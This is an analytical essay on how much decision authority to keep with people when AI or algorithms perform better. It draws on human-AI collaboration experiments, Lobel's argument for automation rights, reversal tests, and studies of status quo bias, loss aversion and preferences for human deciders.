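In September 2024, new participants tried five ways of dividing the work:

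| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the model's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the model's estimates | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with only a rough estimate (one of three values) | 72.5% |
| The model decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The model decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |

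The model alone would have scored 73.3 per cent. People improved on that score, but only when they left the model's confident answers alone. Showing them the model's estimates for the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could also search the web. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent. The benefit of involving people, compared with letting the model decide everything, fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. In the invented office, the best human share also drops sharply, and reducing it to zero would lose little.

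By the same calculation, requiring a person to make every final decision gives results 1.6 percentage points below the best division of work with GPT-4o (the gap in the experiment itself was 2.6 points) and 3.7 points below it with the newer model. The calculated gap grows even though the rule stays the same. With the newer model, people who see its estimates and make every decision would also do worse than the model alone, at 83.0 per cent against 86.4.

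No new participants worked with the newer model. The calculation assumes that people react to an estimate of, say, 0.6 the same way whichever model produces it. That seems reasonable for small changes, but people who learn that a model is usually right might start to copy it.

The participants were also amateurs. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own information. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the model's estimates would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite problem, so the best human share may be quite different in a hospital. The verdicts were also on Wikipedia sentences, so nobody was owed an explanation for them. The experiment is good evidence that the most accurate division of work changes, but it provides little evidence about what value human authority might have beyond accuracy.

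### Lobel's case for automation rights

The law professor Orly Lobel thinks lawmakers are making much the same mistake as the manager who stays at 80 per cent. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers are more likely to insist on a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision) when the stakes are higher, even where there is good evidence that machines do better. She counts hundreds of bills, reports and orders that would restrict AI, and virtually none that would require it. She attributes this partly to status quo bias and loss aversion, along with a general distrust of anything artificial and people's tendency to overrate their own performance.

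Her remedy is a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever it outperforms people. In some cases the law would even forbid a person to intervene. To decide where, policymakers would compare machines with people on six points:

- performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how widely each can provide the service
- how well anyone can explain the decisions
- how easily anyone can trace failures
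- the prospects for improvement
- who is liable when something goes wrong

A shorter piece, *The Case for Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024), has a similar list that also includes the protection of rights such as equality and privacy.

Lobel wants less human authority in many fields, so she passes the reversal test. She is also right that critics often expect machines to be perfect without holding people to any standard. It is harder to determine whether the laws she criticises show status quo bias.

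The lopsided count of laws is weak evidence of it. Governments set many more maximum speed limits than minimum ones because most drivers don't need a law to make them go faster, not because governments think slower is always better. Similarly, companies already have a strong reason to automate if it saves money, so a law is most useful to people who want to slow them down.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also found that American law often pushes people out of decisions without saying so. Online platforms, for instance, are generally not liable for taking down lawful content, and no law requires them to put a person in charge of removals. In early 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos, 5.7 million of which had been flagged by software. Mandatory sentencing laws reduced judges' discretion long before modern AI, although courts later restored much of it.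 But Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned human involvement, so Lobel's claim about explicit rules was roughly right. Lobel herself mentions one exception, which is that aircraft must use autopilot, among other conditions, to fly as close as 1,000 feet above or below each other.

A better way to test Lobel's charge is to ask supporters of a particular bill about both more human control and less. In 2023 and 2024, California's governor vetoed two nearly identical bills that would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Supporters of these bills would presumably reject both two operators per truck and one operator watching ten trucks from an office. They could explain both answers by saying that someone has to be able to take the wheel at once and that a second person would add little. This explanation doesn't depend on past levels of human control. It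 may still be wrong, since Lobel and the governor think that a human override could make the trucks less safe, but that is a disagreement about road safety.

Many supporters of the truck bill also wanted to protect the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers. Lobel says that goal should be kept separate from the question of safety, and Crootof and colleagues warn that people who want to save jobs often say they want to catch errors. These are fair criticisms of the debate, but they don't show status quo bias, because a trucker who opposes driverless trucks may be judging his own interests well.

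Some newer proposals would require more human control than existed in the past. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, surveys recent American laws and bills. One California bill would require a human reviewer to gather independent evidence before an employer could use an algorithm's recommendation to dismiss someone. Many managers did much less before such software existed. Another bill would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Supporters of these bills are hardly trying to preserve the status quo. Lobel's charge fits better where a bill reserves a list of existing tasks for people, as one in Illinois does for nurses. Its supporters need a reason for reserving each task other than that nurses have always done it.

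The comparison Lobel asks for can also favour people. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. An audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have been easier, and 44 per cent is still a dreadful error rate, but it would not be biased to demand human review because of those figures.

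Lobel's lists also leave out some of the roles people serve. Crootof and colleagues describe nine roles for a person in an automated decision, and several have nothing to do with better results. A person might be there to justify the decision to those it affects, to treat them with respect, or to slow the process down. If lawmakers want a person for one of these reasons, the machine's greater accuracy is no objection. But they should say which role they have in mind, because each has different requirements. For example, a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, and one who explains it needs to understand how the machine reached it.

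Lobel therefore seems right that some rules protect an old division of work without a good reason, but she hasn't shown that status quo bias explains the general pattern.

### A double reversal, repeated

The double reversal test is supposed to separate attachment to the status quo from better reasons. Suppose the benefits office has its new program but still lets people decide 80 per cent of cases. A court ruling then brings a wave of unusual claims that the program can't read, which would push the human share to 90 per cent and create a long backlog. To stay at 80 per cent, the office gives the program more routine cases. Two years later the unusual claims stop, and the human share drops to 70 per cent.

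If the program has handled the routine cases well, most people would probably say that the office should not take them back. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, there is then a strong case that the office should have gone from 80 to 70 per cent even without the court ruling.

But the same thing could happen again. Bostrom and Ord imagine a repeated version of their story, in which one poison after another gets into the water and each new therapy leaves people cleverer. They challenge the reader to find the point at which people should have acted differently. In the office, eight cuts of ten percentage points would reduce the human share from 80 per cent to zero. Each cut looks like the one before, so someone who accepts the first seems to have no reason to refuse the last.

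In the invented model, there is a best point to stop, after the sixth round. The first six rounds reduce errors from 8,250 to 6,000, but the seventh adds about 60 errors and the eighth about 190. The staff don't have the formula and see only the number of errors each year. That number would vary by around 75 through chance alone, so they couldn't tell from one year's figures that the seventh round had made things worse. An office that judges each step by whether anything went noticeably wrong could easily go past the best level without realising it.

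The repeated argument is also weaker for authority than for intelligence. Each round in the water story makes the population better able to judge the next one, whereas each round in the office leaves fewer people who know the cases and could tell that something was wrong. By the last round, there may be nobody left who can judge whether people should take the cases back.

Inertia may also affect the answers. Poisoning the water to keep people's intelligence where it was would be absurd, so the judgement that people should leave the water alone is very unlikely to come from status quo bias. Taking some routine cases back from a program could be sensible, but by then the program's control of those cases is the status quo, and people may leave it in place for that reason. To check, the office could ask whether it would give the program those cases today if staff were still deciding them. If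 it would leave the cases with whoever already has them, the double reversal test has introduced a new status quo bias instead of removing the old one.

Someone could also run the test in the other direction. Suppose a staff shortage threatens to lower the human share, so the office trains more caseworkers, and then the shortage ends. If the office would rather keep the extra caseworkers than dismiss them, there is a case for training them even without a shortage. Repeated often enough, this argument leads to people deciding everything, so the repeated test does not inherently favor machines. It shows that small steps need a stopping point, which has to be based on reasons about the level itself, such as how many people the office needs to check the program and replace it if necessary.

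### Authority with many dimensions

The share of cases that people decide is only one part of their authority. Suppose that staff at the benefits office spend eight minutes on each of 80,000 cases. If the program takes over 60,000 of these and the office keeps all its staff, they can spend 32 minutes on each of the remaining 20,000. They then decide a quarter as many cases, but have four times as long to form their own view of each one. Someone has to decide whether this gives them more authority or less before anyone can apply a reversal test to "human authority".

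Lawmakers have the same trouble. The bills that Khan surveys variously require "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". Some would let a person reject or modify the machine's recommendation, while others require only a report on whether a person took part. It is also unclear whether a nurse with a right to override a computer has more authority than a nurse had before the computer was introduced.

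Bostrom and Ord faced a similar problem with intelligence. They don't assume it is a single thing, and they suggest their argument could apply to particular abilities, such as memory or verbal fluency. People can likewise test authority one component at a time: the share of cases, the minutes per case, the right to overrule the machine, or the power to change its rules or switch it off.

An old arrangement with many components is even less likely to have been the best one. Suppose it had five, and each had a one in five chance of being close enough to its best value. If those chances were independent, the chance that all five were close enough is only 1 in 3,125.

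But it also becomes easier to reject two opposite changes for good reasons. A caseworker might oppose deciding more cases because she would have to rush them, and oppose deciding fewer because the office would then dismiss half her colleagues. She might gladly decide fewer cases if the number of colleagues stayed the same. She claimed only that the old arrangement was better than two particular alternatives, not that it was the best possible. To learn more, a critic has to ask about combinations of changes, of which there are very many.

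Agarwal and colleagues faced this problem even in their simple task, where there were far too many ways to divide statements and share the model's estimates to try them all. Instead, they measured how often people are right at each level of the model's confidence and calculated the best policy from that. This worked because they had one measurable aim, which was accuracy in their main analysis. A benefits office that also cares about respect, explanations and the power to change course would first have to decide how much each is worth.

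The reversal test is most useful for a narrow rule. Washington state passed a law in 2026 that requires a physician to review any decision by an algorithm that would deny someone a healthcare benefit. Applying the test means asking whether physicians should also review approvals, and whether they should review only a sample of denials. Someone who says no to both can answer that a wrongful denial may leave a patient without treatment, that every such patient deserves a check, and that a wrongful approval mostly costs money. This argument would be just as good if no physician had ever reviewed a claim. Virginia's 2025 law, by contrast, requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Nobody can say whether more or less involvement would be better until the state explains what the person is supposed to do.

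## Experiments on status quo bias and loss aversion

People may prefer an old level of human control for good reasons, or because they favour whatever is already in place. Experimenters can measure this bias by offering different people the same options and changing only which one is the status quo. They have done this mostly with investments, household services and coffee mugs.

### Choices with and without a status quo

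In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. The students were not paid, and nothing depended on their answers. In one question, a great-uncle leaves the student a large sum of money to invest in a moderate-risk share, a high-risk share, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In other versions, he leaves a portfolio that already consists largely of one of the four, and changing the investments costs almost nothing. When the inheritance was cash, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 per cent when the portfolio was already largely municipal bonds and 21 per cent when it was largely one of the other three.

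Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to six such questions and estimated that if a share $N$ of people choose an option when nothing is the status quo, about $0.17 + 0.83N$ choose it when it is the status quo. The least popular options gain the most. An option that half of people would otherwise choose rises to about 59 per cent, and one that a tenth would choose rises to about 25 per cent.

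Another of their questions, which involves a past level directly, asks students to act as a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and nearby farmers. All the students had the same information about how much water each side needed, but they read different accounts of how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. If he had given it 100,000 acre-feet, students gave it 153,000 on average. If he had given it 200,000, they gave it 183,000, and if he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. From the lowest past level to the highest, the students' average rose by roughly a quarter as much as the past level did. Some of this influence may have been sensible, since a commissioner who had been through a drought might have known something that wasn't in the figures.

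Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with American participants recruited online. They estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. In the first round, 311 people answered two questions, and a year later 316 people answered all four. Status quo bias appeared clearly when people divided a budget between car safety and road safety. It also appeared when they chose investments or a college job, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. It hardly appeared when they chose the colour of a new car.

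Xiao and colleagues suggest an explanation for the exception. Someone who wants a different colour only has to tell the dealer and knows exactly what they will get, whereas someone who changes jobs may have to move house and may dislike the new colleagues. If participants read such costs and risks into the questions, part of the measured bias was ordinary caution. Caution probably doesn't explain all of it, because the bias still appeared in the investment question, which ruled out any significant cost of switching.

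### Electricity customers in California

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied households that had actually lived with different arrangements. One group of Californian customers had a much more reliable electricity supply than the other. Each household ranked six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was its current service. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, report the first choices:

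| Current service | Preferred their current service | Preferred the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60.2% | 5.7%, with rates 30% lower |
| Unreliable | 58.3% | 5.8%, with rates 30% higher |

The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity, so it is unlikely that one simply cared far more about reliability. Beenstock, Goldin and Haitovsky, in *Response bias in a conjoint analysis of power outages*, also found strong resistance to change among Israeli households.

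The Californian households were not randomly assigned to their service, though, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them. A family that owns torches and a camping stove has less to gain from a more reliable supply. Because households can adapt in this way, both groups could be right to keep the service they have, but neither group's answer shows that its level of reliability would be best for a household starting afresh.

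### Leaving the experience machine

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard ran a similar experiment on a much bigger choice. It reversed a 1974 thought experiment by Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which many philosophers take as proof that people value reality as well as pleasure. De Brigard asked participants to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and then to decide whether to leave.

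*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87 per cent of De Brigard's students preferred to stay in the experience machine when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did even when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. If contact with reality were all that mattered, hardly anyone would have turned down Monaco. De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, so the true figure for Monaco could easily be 20 points higher or lower. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still argues that biases such as status quo bias affect the choice.

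Later experiments suggest that status quo bias only partly explains why people reject the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) found that 84 per cent of his students chose reality in Nozick's original story. He then changed the story step by step, until students were advising a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so that neither was the status quo. Support for the machine rose by 40 percentage points, but in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) he attributes only 12 of them to removing the status quo. When Rowland kept the divided life and made the two futures equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

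Weijers also investigated what people might be attached to. In a new group that considered plugging in alone, 42 per cent thought they should. The figure rose to 68 per cent in another group, whose scenario said that all their friends and relatives had already decided to enter machines of their own. At least some of what looks like attachment to the status quo is therefore attachment to particular people. Similarly, caseworkers who want to keep an old way of working may care mostly about the colleagues they would lose.

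### Loss aversion

The most common explanation of status quo bias is loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It requires a reference point, the state against which people count outcomes as gains or losses. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it with a value function. If $x$ is the change from the reference point, its value to the person is

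$$v(x) = x^{\alpha} \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} \text{ for losses}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, and a person with $\lambda = 1$ has none. The exponent $\alpha$ is usually a little below 1, so each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\lambda = 2.25$ and $\alpha = 0.88$.

Suppose someone with these values is offered a coin toss in which she could lose $100. Losing would have a value of about −129, while winning $100 would have a value of only about 58, so she would refuse an even bet. She would need a prize of about $250 to accept (ignoring any tendency to misjudge the odds).

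The same asymmetry can keep people where they are even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a household values a reliable supply and a cheap one at 10 units each, and counts losses double. Whichever it has now, switching gains it 10 but the loss counts as 20, so it keeps what it has, much like most of the Californians.

Kahneman and colleagues tested loss aversion with 77 students and university mugs. Some students owned a mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others had no mug and named the lowest amount of cash they would take instead of one. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 and the typical non-owner only $3.12. In a third group, students could buy a mug with their own money, and the typical offer was $2.87. So owners' reluctance to part with their mugs explains most of the gap between owners' and buyers' prices.

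### The dispute over its size and generality

David Gal ran a version of the mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003 and got the usual result. But he told Undark (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, 2021) that his participants "just didn't really care very much" about the mugs. He began to suspect that inertia explained the result. A person who sees little difference between a mug and some cash has no reason to trade, even if losing the mug wouldn't hurt.

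Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that social scientists still believe in a general law of loss aversion despite evidence against it, and that the relative impact of losses and gains depends on context. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, dispute some of their evidence, although the word "contingent" in the title suggests that the two sides disagree less than it seems.

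The largest survey of the evidence, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), supports loss aversion on average. It combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean $\lambda$ of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That is slightly below the famous estimate of 2.25, which came from 25 graduate students who had no money at stake. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), cites two smaller surveys that found lower values, 1.49 for consumers choosing between brands and 1.31 for gambles with both gains and losses.

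These averages don't settle Gal's objection. Brown and colleagues left out many studies that compare buying and selling prices, because those studies were not designed to estimate $\lambda$. The evidence is therefore stronger for risky choices about money than for why people keep mugs.

People also differ widely in how loss averse they are. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured the attitudes of 1,524 participants in two experiments. About three quarters were loss averse, and the rest gave more weight to gains than to losses. They cite other research that found up to 59 per cent of the general population giving more weight to gains. So a particular defender of the old ways may not be loss averse, even if the average person is.

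### Loss aversion as a distortion of judgement

Loss aversion could be relevant to a past level of human control in three ways. It might distort people's judgement of that level, it might make losing control painful, or it might correctly reflect that losses deserve extra weight, whether or not anyone feels them.

Bostrom and Ord treat loss aversion mainly as a distortion. They describe an experiment in which participants imagined that a disease was about to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other participants read about the same two programs in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble. The two descriptions differed only in their zero point, which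 was 600 deaths in the first and no deaths in the second.

An office that gives more cases to a program can describe the change as a loss of human decisions or as a gain in correct decisions. If someone supports the old level of human control only when they hear the first description, their support is weak evidence that the old level was good. Support for the program that depends on hearing the second description is equally weak evidence for the program, so a fair judge would want to read both.

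### Felt losses and the people who remember

A loss can also hurt, and the pain counts even if it comes from a psychological quirk. A caseworker who is proud of her judgement may be miserable when a program takes over her decisions. Bostrom and Ord accept that such reactions are among the consequences of a change. They add that a decision maker may misjudge their strength, and that people tend to overestimate how long their feelings will last.

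Even if the feelings of each person last, the people themselves move on. Suppose an office has 1,000 caseworkers and takes away some of their authority, which brings benefits worth 1,000 units a year. (The numbers are invented.) Each caseworker who had the old authority suffers a loss worth 5 units a year until she leaves. A tenth of the staff leave every year, and their replacements feel no loss because they never had it. The felt loss in year $t$ is then

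$$L(t) = 5{,}000 \times 0.9^{\,t-1}.$$

In the first year, the felt loss is five times the benefit. By the seventeenth year, it is smaller than the benefit, and its total never exceeds 50,000 units. The total benefit matches the total felt loss after about 50 years and keeps growing. An office might reasonably reject a change whose benefits take so long to outweigh the felt loss, but it could not cite that loss as a reason to keep the old level forever.

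Real choices of health plan at Harvard University show how an attachment can fade as newcomers arrive. In 1980, 62 per cent of enrolled employees had the same plan, but competing plans then grew. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that in 1986, among employees aged 42 to 51, 43 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old plan, compared with 23 per cent of those who had enrolled in the previous two years. Few people switched in any year, so the old plan's share fell mostly because newcomers chose other plans. These figures measure choices, not feelings, and some long-standing members may have stayed to keep a doctor they liked.

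However, people may still feel a loss after everyone who held the old authority is gone. The experiments by Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that reference points depend partly on what people expect. In one, participants decided how many rows of blurred Greek text to copy. There was an even chance that their pay would depend on the amount they copied; otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, regardless of their work. The researchers changed the odds of getting the $20, which altered how much participants expected to earn but not what an extra row was worth. More loss-averse participants responded more strongly to the change, as the theory predicts, although expectations did not fully explain their behavior.

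If expectations set the reference point, a caseworker who joins after the program arrives normally feels no loss. But a young doctor whose training prepared her to choose treatments could feel the loss of authority she never held. Law, professional teaching and family stories can sustain such expectations. The pain fades when people stop expecting the old level of control, which may take more than a generation or much less.

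The loss people feel is therefore a reason to be careful about *how* to make a change. Waiting does not help much, because new staff become attached to the old arrangement in the meantime. An office could instead let existing caseworkers keep their authority and give the new role only to people who apply for it knowing what it involves. Then hardly anyone would have to give anything up, although running two sets of rules might be awkward.

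People can also lose something important without feeling it. Someone who grew up without elections may not miss them, but still has no peaceful way to remove a bad government. Because people adapt, the pain of a loss is a poor reason to preserve a past level, and the absence of pain is equally poor evidence that the new level is good enough.

### Extra weight for losses in themselves

Many people think losses matter more even when they happen to someone else. In a telephone survey by Kahneman and colleagues, 71 per cent of respondents thought it unfair for a car dealer to respond to a shortage by charging $200 above the list price, but only 42 per cent thought it unfair for him to end a $200 discount. Similarly, 63 per cent thought it unfair for an employer in a struggling town to cut wages by 7 per cent when there was no inflation, but only 22 per cent objected to a 5 per cent rise when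 inflation was 12 per cent. Real wages fall by about the same amount in both cases.

The wage example makes these judgements look unreliable, because it is hard to see why the number on a payslip should matter so much when people can buy the same things either way. Better reasons to protect what people already have include a promise or the plans they have built on it. Some philosophers also give extra weight to valuable things that already exist. Measuring $\lambda$ cannot justify these reasons, so they need a separate defence.

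Suppose, though, that losses really should count double. In the invented benefits office, staff decided 80 per cent of cases before the better program arrived. If each human decision is worth 0.02 of an error, the best share with the new program is 36 per cent. Counting losses double raises the cost of giving up a human decision to 0.04 of an error, so an office that starts at 80 per cent should reduce the human share only to

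$$1 - \frac{0.1 - 0.04}{0.125} = 0.52.$$

An office that starts with few human decisions has to accept extra errors to get more of them. Those errors are now the losses. Counting them double has the same effect as halving the value of a human decision to 0.01, so this office should stop at

$$1 - \frac{0.1 - 0.01}{0.125} = 0.28.$$

An office that is already between 28 and 52 per cent should stay where it is. Giving extra weight to losses can therefore justify keeping a level that is somewhat too high or too low, but not one of 80 per cent. Keeping that level would require losses to count 3.75 times as much as gains, well above the average that Brown and colleagues found.

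The calculation also implies that two offices with the same staff, program and claimants should end up at 52 and 28 per cent only because they started at different levels. That may be acceptable for a person choosing between a mug and cash, since her feelings are part of what she is choosing for. It is much harder to explain to a claimant whose case one office would give to a person and the other to a machine. Once an office has settled at the lower level, returning to the historical level also involves losses, so the extra weight on losses then counts against going back.

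### From mugs to institutions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory. Decision makers there have often defended the current arrangement in public, they work with others who are used to it, and they may not notice that they have a choice. Institutions also have real transition costs, which make people more likely to keep the old arrangement but also make it harder to show that keeping it is a mistake.

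Car insurance choices in New Jersey and Pennsylvania are closer to decision authority than the mug example is, because they involve a legal power. Drivers could choose between a cheaper policy that limited their right to sue and a more expensive one that kept the full right. The cheaper policy was the default in New Jersey, and the more expensive one was the default in Pennsylvania. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which 75 per cent of Pennsylvanians kept the full right, while only 20 per cent of people in New Jersey paid to get it. Many drivers may never have thought about the question, which would fit Gal's idea of inertia better than loss aversion. Either way, the default set by law can strongly affect how many people hold a legal power.

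The comparison with institutions is weaker when the gains and losses fall on different people. A mug owner who sells her mug gets the money herself, but in a benefits office a caseworker may lose authority while a claimant gets a faster or more accurate decision. The caseworker's $\lambda$ measures how she weighs her own losses against her own gains, not how much of the claimant's benefit should be sacrificed to spare her. Kahneman and colleagues also note that loss aversion mainly affects things that people have bought to use, so a shopkeeper doesn't experience each mug she sells as a loss. A caseworker is supposed to use her authority for other people's benefit, but she may still feel that it is hers.

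A closer test would repeat the Californian survey in two similar job centres, one where staff decide most cases and one where a program does. If people at each centre preferred their own arrangement, their answers would provide little support for either level of human control, and researchers would have to ask what each group had adjusted to.

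## Studies of whether people want humans to decide

Under Nebel's test, a preference for human deciders is probably status quo bias if it disappears where a machine has had the job for years. A survey showing only that most people prefer human deciders isn't enough to apply this test, because nearly all the respondents grew up with human deciders.

### Paying to decide for oneself

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much money people would give up to keep control of a decision. Each participant could choose a project herself or let a partner choose, and she stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make before she would hand over the choice. At exactly that level of effort, she should have found keeping the choice and giving it up equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble over money, and she later priced both gambles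 when control was not at stake. On average, participants valued the gamble from giving up control about 17 per cent more than the gamble from keeping it, which means they had been willing to sacrifice that difference to stay in charge.

But the participant held the right to decide from the start, so part of that 17 per cent may be reluctance to give up something she already had. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, avoided this problem by having people choose between two bets, neither of which was already theirs. One bet paid if the participant answered a quiz question correctly, and the other paid if her partner answered a different question correctly. Participants had already estimated how likely each answer was to be right. If they had followed their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the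 time.

A 2012 working paper of the same title by Owens, Grossman and Fackler gives more detail. Each bet paid $20 or nothing, and most of the participants were students. The average participant gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 of expected winnings to bet on herself, depending on the method of calculation. This means she would still back herself if she thought her partner was 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to be right. When the gap was more than 20 points, almost everyone chose the better bet. By the stricter method, 18 of 69 participants paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it and 45 did neither.

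This looks like a real preference for control that doesn't depend on a status quo, but it is a preference for deciding for oneself. A person who applies for a benefit doesn't decide her own case, whether a caseworker or a program does. The caseworker might enjoy the control, but the control premium gives the applicant no reason to prefer the caseworker to the program.

The invented benefits office shows how much difference this could make. With the new program, the office makes the fewest errors, 6,000 a year, when staff decide 20 per cent of cases. If caseworkers could keep any case unless the program was at least 3 percentage points more likely to get it right, they would keep 44 per cent of cases and the office would make 360 extra errors. If they insisted on 6 points, they would keep 68 per cent, still below the old 80 per cent, and the office would make 1,440 extra errors. The caseworkers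 would get the satisfaction of deciding but claimants would suffer the errors, whereas in the quiz each participant paid for her own control.

People may also be reluctant to hand a decision to another person, not only to a machine. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. They measured participants' willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, but they delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agent performed better than they did. A manager who refuses to let a program choose her staff may therefore be defending her own authority rather than human authority in general. If so, her refusal is weak evidence of how many decisions humans should make.

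### Choosing between a person and a program

Psychologists have reported distrust of algorithms since the 1950s. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) describes well-known 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and many then preferred a human forecaster who had done worse. By 2019 other researchers had found cases in which people preferred an algorithm's advice, so "algorithm aversion" is not universal. The programs in the early studies were far less capable than current ones, and participants had much less experience of using such programs than people have now.

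Recent surveys still find strong support for having humans decide when the stakes are high. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten situations, most of which involved a serious risk. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. Giving some participants a short account of the data behind the algorithm reduced the majority by 11 percentage points, while an account of the human's expertise increased it by only 3. People with good experiences of algorithms tended to prefer the algorithm once they had read about its data.

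The survey therefore suggests that some of the support for humans comes from not knowing what the algorithm does. A preference that changes after a few sentences of information is a weak basis for a permanent rule. But most of the support for humans remained, and the 11-point change doesn't show whether this remaining support came from a considered view or from habit.

The result also depends on what researchers ask people to do. In an online experiment, Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) had participants evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. They did not systematically favour answers from humans. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports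 that those who must decide strongly prefer human advice. So a patient may think a program's answer is good and still want to hear it from a doctor before having an operation. She may want someone to question or blame, which she doesn't need when she is only evaluating answers.

*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom claimed welfare benefits, whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide a benefit claim. Participants were told that public servants would take eight weeks, while the program would take between one and six weeks less but wrongly reject more people. They rated their preference from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"). Among those who answered from their own point of view, cutting the wait by a week offset a loss of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy.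 Claimants were more reluctant than other people to let the program decide.

This is more informative than a vote for humans or machines, because it shows what people would give up. A government could use such answers to help set a target level of human control, although it would have to decide whether claimants' answers should count for more. But public servants were always the starting point, so a wrongful rejection by the program looked like a loss and a quicker decision looked like a gain.

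Loss aversion could make this matter a great deal. Suppose that someone counts losses double, and that 2.4 points of accuracy is the most she would give up for each week saved. If $w$ is the value of a week to her and $a$ the value of a point of accuracy, then

$$w = 2 \times 2.4\,a = 4.8\,a.$$

Now suppose that the program is the existing system and that public servants would be slower but more accurate. The extra waiting is then the loss, so she would switch to public servants only if each extra week added at least $2w/a = 9.6$ points of accuracy. If each extra week added between 2.4 and 9.6 points, she would keep whichever decider she started with. Nobody knows whether real claimants would behave this way, but researchers could find out by running the same survey with the starting point reversed.

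### Changing who is already in place

Tariq and colleagues did reverse the starting point, though with a different question. They told 594 Americans about a college that had used either a human admissions officer or a computer program for the past ten years. Participants were told that about 85 per cent of colleges did the same, and that switching would take a lot of time and resources. They then read about a test in which either the human or the program tried to pick out the 30 of 100 former students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them.

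Participants then answered the question "Which college admissions approach do you think the commission should recommend" for the state's next five-year plan. They could choose human officers or algorithms. A second experiment, with 605 people, used the same design for a company that checks loudspeakers for faults, where the human or the program missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers. Working from the published percentages, the shares who recommended *humans* were:

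| Task | Already in place | After a human's mistakes | After a program's mistakes | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 89% | 72% |
| Admissions | Program | 18% | 81% | 49% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 94% | 71% |
| Loudspeakers | Program | 7% | 69% | 38% |

Support for humans fell by 23 percentage points in admissions and by 33 in quality control when the program was already in place. This is direct evidence that much of the apparent preference for human deciders depends on which decider people think of as normal. Even if a survey found 72 per cent support for human admissions officers, the same people might have been evenly split if programs had been doing the job for ten years.

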